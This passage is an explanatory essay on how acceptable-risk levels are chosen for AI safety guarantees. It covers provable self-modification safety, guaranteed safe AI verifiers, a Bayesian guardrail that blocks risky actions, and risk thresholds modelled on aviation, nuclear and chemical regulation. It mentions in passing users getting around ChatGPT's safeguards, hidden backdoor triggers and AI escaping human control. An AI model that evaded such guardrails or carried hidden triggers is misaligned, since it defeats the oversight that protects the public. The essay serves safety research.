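# Acceptable risk in AI safety guarantees: who sets the number, by what standard, and with what effect

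## From proof of safety to a bound on the probability of harm

An AI safety guarantee is a claim about the harm an AI system can do, supported by a mathematical argument or measurements. The strongest kind rules out a harm altogether, while a weaker kind sets an upper limit on its probability. Researchers first pursued the strongest kind, for hypothetical machines that rewrite their own code, and many have since moved towards the weaker kind, which requires someone to decide whether the limit is low enough.

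The *probability* of a harm is how likely it is over a stated period or number of uses. Its *severity* is how bad it would be, measured, for example, in deaths or money. *Risk* combines the two, so comparing a one-in-ten chance of a power cut with a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic requires knowing how severe each would be. A *harm bound* is a guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the probability of a specified harm is no higher than a stated value. A *risk threshold* is a limit, set in advance, on the probability and severity of harm that a company, regulator or society will accept.

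Suppose an engineer shows that an AI system running a chemical plant has at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a leak that kills ten or more people, provided the sensors behave as modelled. This result is a harm bound. Suppose also that the regulator has decided to accept a chance of no more than one in a million per year for such a leak. This limit is a risk threshold, though a usable threshold has to specify more. The engineer's bound is ten times the threshold, so it doesn't show that the plant meets it, although the true probability may be far lower than the bound. The engineer found the bound by studying the plant, but no further study of the plant will produce the threshold, because the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept.

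### The hope of a provably stable AI

The early hope of doing without such numbers is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group formerly called the Singularity Institute. MIRI worried most about an AI good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and so become even better at improving it. Such an AI might start with harmless goals and lose them along the way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) calls the institute's answer "Friendly AI", meaning an AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable as it improves itself.

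They expected a proof about such an AI to cover what it is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, rather than what it would bring about in the world. Reading the program of the chess computer Deep Blue would not tell anyone whether it was going to beat Kasparov, they pointed out, but it might show that the program looks for winning positions rather than losing ones. A proof of this kind looked feasible to them partly because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic. They also expected that most agents able to foresee the effects of a change to their goals would protect those goals. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people.

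The reason to require proof, even though careful testing is much easier, is that small chances of failure accumulate. An agent that picks a bad tactic can notice and try another, but if it makes a bad change to its own goals, the altered agent may not want to undo it. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that self-modification might take a million sequential code changes, none of which could be allowed to have a catastrophic effect.

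Take a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each rewrite, independent of all the others. (The rate is an illustration; nobody has measured one.) Each rewrite succeeds with probability 0.999999, and the chance that all million succeed is that number multiplied by itself a million times, about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. With ten million rewrites it rises above 99.99%. Holding the total to 1% over a million rewrites would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million each time, and it is hard to see how testing alone could establish that.

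The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the AI gets better at checking its work, so that the chance of failure starts at one in a hundred and falls tenfold with each change, the total chance of failure stays below 2% however many changes it makes. If every possible failure would stem from one shared flaw in the foundations, the total cannot exceed the chance that the flaw exists, regardless of the number of changes.

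That shared-flaw case is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted from proof. Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013) reproduces a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky took chip design as his model, where engineers choose the intermediate steps and a machine verifies the proof. He conceded that a proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, with "no independent sources of failure" along the way. A proof would therefore replace a million separate chances of failure with a doubt about the foundations that would not grow with each rewrite.

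To gauge how large that doubt might be, Muehlhauser looked at cases from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a certain large number, and people later called schemes of this sort "provably secure". But nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest also soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which the theorem did not cover. Other attackers have used measurements of a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A digital signature scheme from 2007 came with a four-page security proof, but two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

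Muehlhauser drew the parallel with AI, arguing that people can never be fully certain that a formal specification captures everything they care about or that a long proof contains no error. He expected the specification problem to be worse for friendliness than for security because it involves so much philosophy. For this reason, MIRI staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". He concluded that a system with a proof of correctness might work and a system without one definitely won't. The cryptographic cases support the first claim but not the second, which depends on the accumulation argument and therefore assumes that failures are independent and don't become rarer as the machine improves.

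### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro still called for proof of safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They imagined attackers who use advanced AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. To prevent this, they proposed requiring proof at every stage. The AI would not output a design without proof that it was safe for humans, data-centre chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without their own safety proof.

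A year later both men co-wrote a broader proposal with fifteen others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of approaches in which an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee. The definition allows guarantees much weaker than proof, although the name suggests the absolute safety promised earlier.

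They started from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. Even a clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous because, by the same arithmetic as before, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a fault. Reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three million clean miles. The inference also fails if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around cars they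 know are automated.

Guaranteed safe AI replaces the bare record with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. For the autonomous car, the world model would cover the other vehicles, the weather and how pedestrians behave, and the specification would contain rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model is needed because whether a steering command is safe depends on what is in the road.

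The formal definition adds that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It also requires the verifier's output to be quantitative and the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". This last requirement is odd in an engineering definition because no engineer can meet it alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one form such criteria might take, a "societal risk curve" that sets how often per year society will tolerate events of each size. This leaves open whether every harm bound requires such a choice.

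The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the bound. If neither is achievable, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges on the correct value with more computation. This is a much weaker guarantee, because the true probability may be above the estimate at any given time.

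"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is level 1. A method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is level 6. To reach level 8, it also needs a formula for how much remains uncovered when it stops. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of harm, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Formal proof is the special case of level 9 in which the bound is zero.

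But that zero is relative to the world model, and the qualification can be expensive. Harm may come about while the assumptions hold or while they fail, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

If engineers derive a one-in-a-million bound from a world model in which they have 99% confidence, they can promise the public only that the probability of harm is at most about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from doubt about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a million steps and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. This is the rewrite problem again, except that the errors come from the machine's interactions with the world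 instead of from its own code.

Using independent detectors can also help. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one dangerous input in a million. Engineers have long used this reasoning to build reliable systems from less reliable parts. The reasoning fails when the same trick gets past both detectors, and a competent attacker would look for such a trick.

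The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must rely on accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Finally, they point out that every other safety method also rests on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. The last reply seems right and is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but none of the three shows that the bound would be low enough to be useful. The point about dangerous plans shows at most that accurate models can exist, perhaps in a form that no human could audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where a model has to cover human behaviour. To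 get around this, they propose that the model list possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier show the system is safe under every one. This is more robust, but safety becomes harder to prove as the set of behaviours grows.

### Where the work stands in 2026

Guarantees of this sort are common in some narrow fields. Engineers routinely write formal safety specifications for automatic controllers, and they can often obtain probabilistic guarantees that a robot will avoid collisions. Researchers have also used AI to translate some simple kinds of program from one programming language to another, with proof that the translation is correct. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is harder, because someone would have to define harm formally and then model what happens when a person acts on the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged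 in 2024 that strong guarantees impose a very high burden even for relatively simple properties of software. They hoped that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science could do much of the work. Because their training would include little about the outside world, these systems would have little opportunity to do harm in it.

There is little public evidence of how far this work has progressed. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea early, as one of the areas in which it looks for research to fund. In ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written in November 2023, Dalrymple predicted that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social phenomena on which human flourishing depends. Dalrymple was more cautious in the abstract, writing that scientific world models and mathematical proofs "may be the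 answer". In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and placed the area inside another one, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which is little evidence either way about whether the research is succeeding. No AI company appears to have claimed a guarantee at the top three levels for a general-purpose model.

MIRI's older question of how an agent could trust the versions of itself that it creates is still open as well. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned Daily Alignment post and so a weak source, reports that Abram Demski and two co-authors have a stability theorem for agents that already know every logical consequence of what they know, which no real machine does. The post relaxes part of that assumption and finds that any error in the agent's forecast of its own future choices carries over into the guarantee and remains an obstacle unless it shrinks towards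 zero as the agent learns.

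## Does a harm bound force a choice of acceptable risk?

The engineer's bound of one in 100,000 for the chemical plant does not settle whether anyone should switch the AI on. The argument that somebody must now choose an acceptable level of risk has three premises:

1. A harm bound establishes that the probability of a harm is at most some number, ε, under stated assumptions.
2. Anyone who relies on the bound to decide whether to use the system must judge whether ε is low enough.
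3. The mathematics behind the bound cannot make that judgement.

Anyone who acts on a harm bound therefore has to choose how much risk to accept. This argument is broadly right, and it applies even to a proof that the leak will never happen, although such a proof leaves no ε to judge. However, people who weigh risks against benefits do not need a fixed threshold.

### What a proof of "never" leaves open

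A proof that the plant will never leak still depends on a world model that may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, whoever switches the system on accepts a risk of up to 1%, just as if the engineers had given a bound of 1%. But the proof's certificate doesn't show that number. If anything, this counts against the proof, because a manager who reads "never" lacks the obvious reason to ask whether the risk is low enough that a figure like "one in 100,000" would provide.

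Other rules that allow no failures have the same weakness. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) compares three rules for deciding when to release a system. Under the usual rule for evaluations, a developer samples the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and releases the model if no more than p% are unsafe. Under the red-teaming rule, skilled users try to provoke unsafe outputs, and the developer releases the model if they find none. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that no more than p% of the system's possible courses of action are unsafe, whatever plausible conditions it starts from. A developer who follows the red-teaming rule accepts an unknown probability of harm, because skilled users can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The guarantee is much stronger, even though it explicitly allows some harm.

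Dalrymple doesn't give p a value, which is reasonable in a plan that covers everything from electricity grids to clinical trials. He does give figures for his other goals. He wants the work to take less than 15 years, and he wants the safeguarded systems to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. For the risk from rogue AI, he says only that it has to fall to "an acceptable level".

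Writing the threshold into the safety specification does not avoid the third premise, because someone still has to choose the threshold. They just choose it earlier, so the verifier can return a pass or a fail without anyone having to judge ε afterwards. In a call for proposals under the same programme, ARIA (2024) sought ways for groups of stakeholders to deliberate about safety specifications and "acceptable risk thresholds". ARIA would not need to fund such deliberation if mathematicians could derive the thresholds.

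Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the hope of proving AI safe, also accepted some risk, at least by 2022. His essay *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would be lethal. In the preamble, he stressed that he was not asking for "provable" alignment, or for certainty that an AI would not kill everyone. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought anyone who got that far could probably get below 5% with only slightly more effort. MIRI later published an edited version with the same odds.

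A 50% chance of a billion deaths is a large improvement on the near-certain extinction he expected otherwise. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Building something weak and harmless would not help, because it could not stop the others. The pivotal feat was whatever would stop them. Someone who put the danger from other developers at 1% would have no reason to accept the same odds, so his odds make more sense as a judgment about one particular choice than as a general limit on risk.

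The statement is limited evidence about the proof tradition, because by 2022 Yudkowsky was no longer asking for proof, and nothing in the essay shows what residual risk he would have accepted when he was. But he had already conceded in 2005 that a proof isn't certain, and anyone who intends to act on an uncertain proof must accept some chance that it is wrong.

### Accepting a risk without naming it

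Plenty of organisations release AI systems without a risk threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that companies making such decisions still "necessarily accept some level of risk". A company that releases a model might, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses instructions from the model to acquire a biological weapon, whether or not anyone at the company has estimated that increase. They found no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. In their view, companies were already implicitly deciding how much risk was acceptable each time they chose to develop or release a system.

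A company that releases an AI system without setting a risk threshold still accepts some risk, but the people who approved the release may not have had any particular number in mind above which they would have refused. Suppose that the company estimates the risk at 0.01% and goes ahead. An observer can conclude that it was willing to accept 0.01% for that release, given what it hoped to gain, but can't tell whether it would have accepted 0.1%, or whether it would accept 0.01% again for a less profitable product. A company that never made an estimate reveals even less, because it would have gone ahead whatever the risk was.

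Several companies use capability thresholds, under which they add safety measures once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company can set such a threshold without estimating probabilities, but the risk from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well prepared everyone else is. Koessler and colleagues found that most companies seemed to set thresholds by asking whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds for persuasion and autonomy chosen this way may allow very different amounts of risk, in which case the company would be tolerating more risk in one area than in the other without having decided to.

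Refusing to release a system because of its harm bound also involves a judgement about acceptable risk. If the plant's managers decline to use an AI because a bound of one in 100,000 isn't low enough, they have judged ε too high. If they leave it switched off because they never read the engineer's report, they have made no judgement about the risk. But they also aren't acting on the bound, and the argument applies only to people who do.

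### A price instead of a limit

A more serious objection is that someone must make a judgement, but it need not be about acceptable risk. Economists usually decide whether a project is worthwhile by comparing its expected benefits with its expected costs. This requires an exchange rate between the two, such as an amount of money per death, but not a line above which every risk is unacceptable.

Let B be the yearly benefit of using the AI, L the number of deaths if the leak happens, v the value placed on preventing one death, and p the yearly probability of a leak. Someone who simply weighs costs and benefits will use the AI if

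B > v × p × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI saves the plant £2 million a year, the leak would kill ten people, and the decision-maker values preventing a death at £2 million. The expected harm equals the benefit when p is 2 million divided by 20 million, or 10% per year. The engineer's bound of one in 100,000 is far below that, so the benefit is greater even if the true probability is as high as the bound allows. If the bound were 20%, the comparison would be inconclusive, because the true probability could be above or below 10%.

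The calculation does produce a maximum acceptable probability, B/(vL), but it differs for every project and would double if the savings doubled. It is also far higher than the regulator's limit for the same leak, which is one in a million per year. A regulator who weighed only costs and benefits would set such a strict limit here only if preventing one death were worth £200 billion. A regulator may well have other reasons for being strict, for instance that the people who live beside the plant would bear the danger and receive none of the savings. Koessler and colleagues note that how regulators and companies choose a criterion for acceptable risk often depends on an ethical view of this kind, which they rarely make explicit.

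Maritime regulators have used an exchange rate between benefits and deaths, as Koessler and colleagues describe. They estimated how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death, measuring benefit by company revenue. They derived the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to shipping. This method would be harder to use for AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific advance may never show up in anyone's revenue. Google's 2018 AI principles committed the company to proceed, where there was a material risk of harm, only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They gave no exchange rate, so how strict the commitment was depends largely on what "substantially" means.

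In other cases, a decision-maker needs neither a limit nor a price. Suppose that human operators at the plant cause such a leak once in a thousand years on average, and that the AI would do the same work at the same cost. A bound of one in 100,000 then shows that the AI is at least a hundred times safer, so the managers can replace the operators without asking how much a life is worth. But this is only because they have already decided to keep the plant open. If they could also close it, they would have to compare a small risk of deaths with the loss of everything the plant produces.

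Comparing two AI systems by their bounds is less reliable. If one system has a bound of one in a million and another has a bound of one in 10,000, the first isn't necessarily safer, because the second may just be harder to analyse.

The argument therefore shows only that anyone who acts on a harm bound when choosing between more benefit and less risk commits to a judgement about whether the benefit is worth a risk that may be as high as ε. This is narrower than setting a risk threshold, because they need not use the same number for every decision, write it down or choose it in advance.

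There may still be good reasons to do all three. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set thresholds beforehand because a company that has already built a system has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. But they don't want a threshold to decide the matter by itself while estimates of AI risk remain so unreliable. They want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and they allow that a company might keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This leaves plenty of room for the motivated reasoning they worry about, but a company that departs from a written threshold can at least be asked to explain why.

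### The cutoff inside an algorithm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, designed a working guardrail program that places an upper limit on the probability that each action an AI proposes will cause harm. The program blocks any action whose limit is above a cutoff, C, which represents the choice of acceptable risk.

Nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, and an action may be safe according to one theory and dangerous according to another. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it always adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the danger, but it may never act, because some member will nearly always predict a high probability of harm.

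The guardrail therefore uses only theories that are plausible enough. It first gives each theory a *prior* weight, which represents how plausible the theory is before any observations. After each observation, it raises the weight of the theories that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then ranks the theories from most to least plausible, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Finally, it compares the highest probability of harm predicted by any of the kept theories with C.

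Let δ be the chance one is willing to take that the guardrail ever discards the true theory. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ multiplied by the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. Their experiment had 1,024 possible theories with equal prior weights, so holding δ to 5% would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000.

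The proof doesn't set C, the cutoff for the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues write only that a verifier can check whether the risk is below "some acceptable level". The proof also leaves open the value of δ, the tolerated probability that the guarantee is wrong. If the bound holds, an action that passes has at most a probability C of causing harm, but if the bound fails, harm may be certain. The overall guarantee for a single action is therefore only that the probability of harm is at most C + δ. With a cutoff of one in a million and a δ of 5%, that limit is about 5%.

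The researchers tested the guardrail with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms, like the levers of slot machines, that give different average rewards. The agent does not know at first which arms are best and learns from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers meant this to model cases where profit conflicts with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they averaged the results over 10,000 games.

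For comparison, the researchers included a guardrail that cheats by using the true probability of an explosion. It allowed almost no explosions when the cutoff C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for the AI that rewrites itself: an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 1 − 0.9^25, or roughly 93%, chance of causing an explosion. This is the experiment's clearest evidence for the claim that mathematics cannot make the judgement, since the guardrail's probabilities were exact and explosions were still frequent because somebody had chosen a bad cutoff.

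When α was close to zero, the honest guardrail took account of so many theories that it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned very little. It did this even when C was fairly high, because it usually overestimated the danger. When α was close to one, the guardrail blocked very little and usually underestimated the danger of an arm that actually had a 50% chance of exploding. The agent then earned more but died more often. With α high and C at 0.1, however, its reward also began to fall, because it often died too early to collect much.

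The experiment could show that some settings were bad without any view about the value of safety, since those settings led to more deaths and less reward. Choosing among the rest requires such a view. Someone who cared only about reward could pick the setting that earned the most, but that would treat an explosion as no worse than the turns it cut short. Someone who considered each explosion a real disaster would choose a stricter setting and accept a lower reward. These two people could disagree about C even if they agreed on every measurement in the experiment.

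A slot machine with 1,024 possible theories is a very simple world. Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method outside it, including how to compute the weights of realistic theories and how to limit the guardrail's excessive caution. The method also requires the true theory to be among those considered, which the researchers could ensure in a game they built themselves.

### From one action to a billion

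The cutoff applies to one action at a time, but a regulator is more likely to care about the risk over a whole year. Converting between the two requires the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several harms is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The rule holds whether or not the harms are independent.

Suppose that society will accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that an AI system causes a certain catastrophe, and that the system takes a billion actions per year. Dividing the budget equally allows each action a probability of

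10^−6 / 10^9 = 10^−15,

or one in a million billion. A cutoff of 0.1, which was already lethal over 25 turns, is a hundred trillion times too high.

A figure like 10^−15 would have to come from a model, because no one could confirm it by watching the system work. To be 95% confident of a failure rate that low from the system's record alone, a tester would need to see about three million billion actions without a catastrophe, which would take three million years at a billion actions per year.

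A developer may also learn from the model that such a strict limit is unnecessary. If the failures are independent, the union bound is almost exact and 10^−15 is about right. If a single hidden flaw determines whether all the actions fail or none do, each action could have a one-in-a-million chance of failure without exceeding the budget. The permitted risk per action can therefore vary by a factor of a billion depending on how the failures are related, and a developer who doesn't know how they are related has to assume the worst and use the lower figure.

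The budget need not be the same for every action either. Most of the billion actions might be harmless, such as correcting someone's spelling. If the developer could show that all but a thousand had no chance of causing the catastrophe, each of those thousand could be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it. But someone would have to decide which thousand actions get that allowance.

With the guardrail, δ also counts towards the budget. It counts only once because it covers the whole period, so the yearly total for n actions is at most nC + δ. Keeping that total under one in a million requires a δ below one in a million, which even in the slot-machine game would require an α below about one in a billion. The experiment suggests that a guardrail with such a small α would block nearly every action, at least until the agent had learned a great deal, and an agent that may not act has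 little opportunity to learn. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

A fixed cutoff also doesn't stop the yearly risk from growing. If customers use the system twice as much, the upper bound on the total chance of catastrophe doubles, even though every action still passes the same test. To stay within a yearly risk budget, the developer would have to lower the cutoff as use increases, or stop the system once the budget was used up.

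## What a risk threshold must specify

A developer who has to keep the risk from an AI system below "one in a million" cannot tell from that number alone whether the system complies. The limit must also specify which harm it covers and how severe that harm must be, over what period, in what place, through which causes, whether it applies to the total risk or only to an increase, and whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. The chemical plant's regulator had settled most of these by setting a limit for leaks that kill ten or more people, at one plant, in one year. Harm from an AI system is not confined to one site, so each choice is harder, and each can change how strict the limit is without changing the number.

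### Harm, period and place

Aviation's risk limit looks far stricter than nuclear power's, partly because it is set per hour rather than per year. In the United States, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aeroplane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 10^−9 (one in a billion) per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 10^−4 (one in 10,000) per plant-year, which is one year of operation at one plant.

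The first number is 100,000 times smaller, but it applies per hour rather than per year. An aeroplane that flies 3,000 hours a year could meet the limit with a three-in-a-million yearly chance of such a failure, and a fleet of 10,000 of them could have one about every 33 years. The harms also differ, since losing an airliner can kill hundreds of people, whereas the nuclear limit concerns the death of one person.

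A risk threshold can limit a harm other than death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, advises planners on whether to allow housing near chemical plants. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE bases this advice on the chance that a resident receives "a dangerous dose, or worse". Some people would survive a dangerous dose, so a limit of one in a million on the chance of receiving one is stricter than the same limit on the chance of dying.

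A threshold can also refer to an event that comes before any harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of harm, because it doesn't require predicting the attack. But the acceptable level is harder to choose, since it depends on what the group would do with the weapon.

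For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' yearly planning. But developing a biological weapon can take several years. If a group starts work with a model's help and attacks three years later, a limit that covers only harm within 12 months of release would not count the attack. A longer period would include it, but would require forecasting risk in a world that may have changed a great deal.

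A threshold must specify the area it covers because risk usually falls with distance. Under a 1983 policy, the US nuclear regulator assessed the risk to individuals among people within one mile of a plant, and the risk to society among the population within 50 miles. Including people farther away in the first group would have lowered the average risk without making anyone safer. Koessler and colleagues think an AI threshold may need to cover the whole world, since companies sell their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected computer. A national regulator that counted only domestic harm would treat a model as safe if it harmed only people abroad.

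### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N curve

*Individual risk* is the chance that a given person dies from an activity. *Societal risk* concerns the chance that a single event kills many people. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it. If the plant can only kill them one at a time, there is about a one-in-1,000 chance of a single death each year. If the only possible accident would kill all of them, there is a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths each year. The individual risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but many people would regard the two plants as very different.

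HSE uses both measures. It treats an individual risk of one in a million per year as very low, and a risk above one in 10,000 per year to a member of the public as generally unacceptable. For a technology used everywhere, limits on individual risk can permit a lot of harm. If everyone on Earth had a one-in-a-million chance of dying from AI each year, about 8,000 people would die from it in an average year.

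Regulators often show societal risk with an *F-N curve*. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes usually go up in multiples of ten. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) constructs the curve by adding together the frequencies of all accidents at least as deadly as N. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills 100 or more people also kills ten or more.

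A regulator sets a limit by drawing a line on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve goes above the line at any point. HSE gives one point on such a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. To extend this to other numbers of deaths, someone has to choose a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, gave inspectors of major chemical sites a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The line is then

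F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

The same guidance put a second line a hundred times lower, below which it considered the risk broadly acceptable.

An imaginary plant has three possible accidents. One kills ten people and happens once in 2,000 years on average, another kills 100 and happens once in 20,000 years, and the worst kills 1,000 and happens once in 50,000 years.

| Deaths, N | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths at the plant | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
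|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | about 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | about 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The plant easily meets HSE's limit for 50 deaths but fails the one for 1,000, because its worst accident is twice as frequent as that limit allows. A regulator who checked only the 50-death limit would have missed the problem.

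Lines of this kind can also produce odd results. This plant would cause an average of 0.03 deaths a year. Another plant, with accidents that kill one, ten, 100 and 1,000 people, could touch the upper line at all four points without crossing it, so it would pass despite causing an average of about 0.037 deaths a year. Someone who thinks one disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents might accept this result, but someone who cares only about the number of deaths would not.

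HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even the risk of a dam bursting. The table therefore shows how to read an F-N curve and does not propose limits for AI. The format is still useful for AI because a single model might help someone commit a small fraud or start a pandemic, and one pair of numbers cannot set a sensible limit for both.

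### Which causes count, and compared with what?

A threshold needs a rule for excluding harms that are only distantly connected to an activity. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They consider this too broad, because a widely used model contributes slightly to a great many events. One possible rule is to count only direct effects. This would include attacks by people who use the model maliciously but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

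Developers can apply such a rule only to uses they have thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

The law can also exclude a cause of harm for reasons unrelated to how much risk it poses. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space flights in the United States, revised its risk limits in 2016, the company ACTA objected that they did not cover a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and eventually falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed that they did not, because its legal powers cover only spacecraft that return on purpose.

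For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually limit the *marginal risk*, the increase the AI system causes over some baseline. They want this increase stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A harm that only AI could cause, such as an AI system escaping human control, has a baseline of zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

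Choosing the baseline is the hard part, and Koessler and colleagues leave it open. It could be the world without current AI systems, the world with competitors' systems, or the world with the company's own earlier systems as well. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is one in 1,000 without AI, and access to any one of five similar models raises it to three in 1,000. The other four models add nothing, because an attacker needs only one. Each of the five developers can then truthfully report that its own model adds no risk given its competitors' models, even though the five models together have tripled the risk.

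The but-for test has the same flaw. If any one of the models had not existed, the attacker would have used another, so no single model counts as a cause.

Measuring from a world without AI corrects this but overcounts. Each developer's marginal risk is then two in 1,000, and adding the five together gives ten in 1,000, five times the real increase. Overstating the danger is the better mistake if the purpose is to limit the whole industry's effect on the public. The drawback is that if a competitor has already published a model that anyone can download, a developer that holds back a similar one gives up the benefits and may prevent no harm.

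Including models that competitors are *expected* to release would make matters worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly in part because it expected the others to do the same.

### One limit or many

The FAA's 2016 revision also shows that how strict a limit is depends on how many hazards share it. Until then, a commercial launch had to meet three separate limits of 30 in a million, for falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

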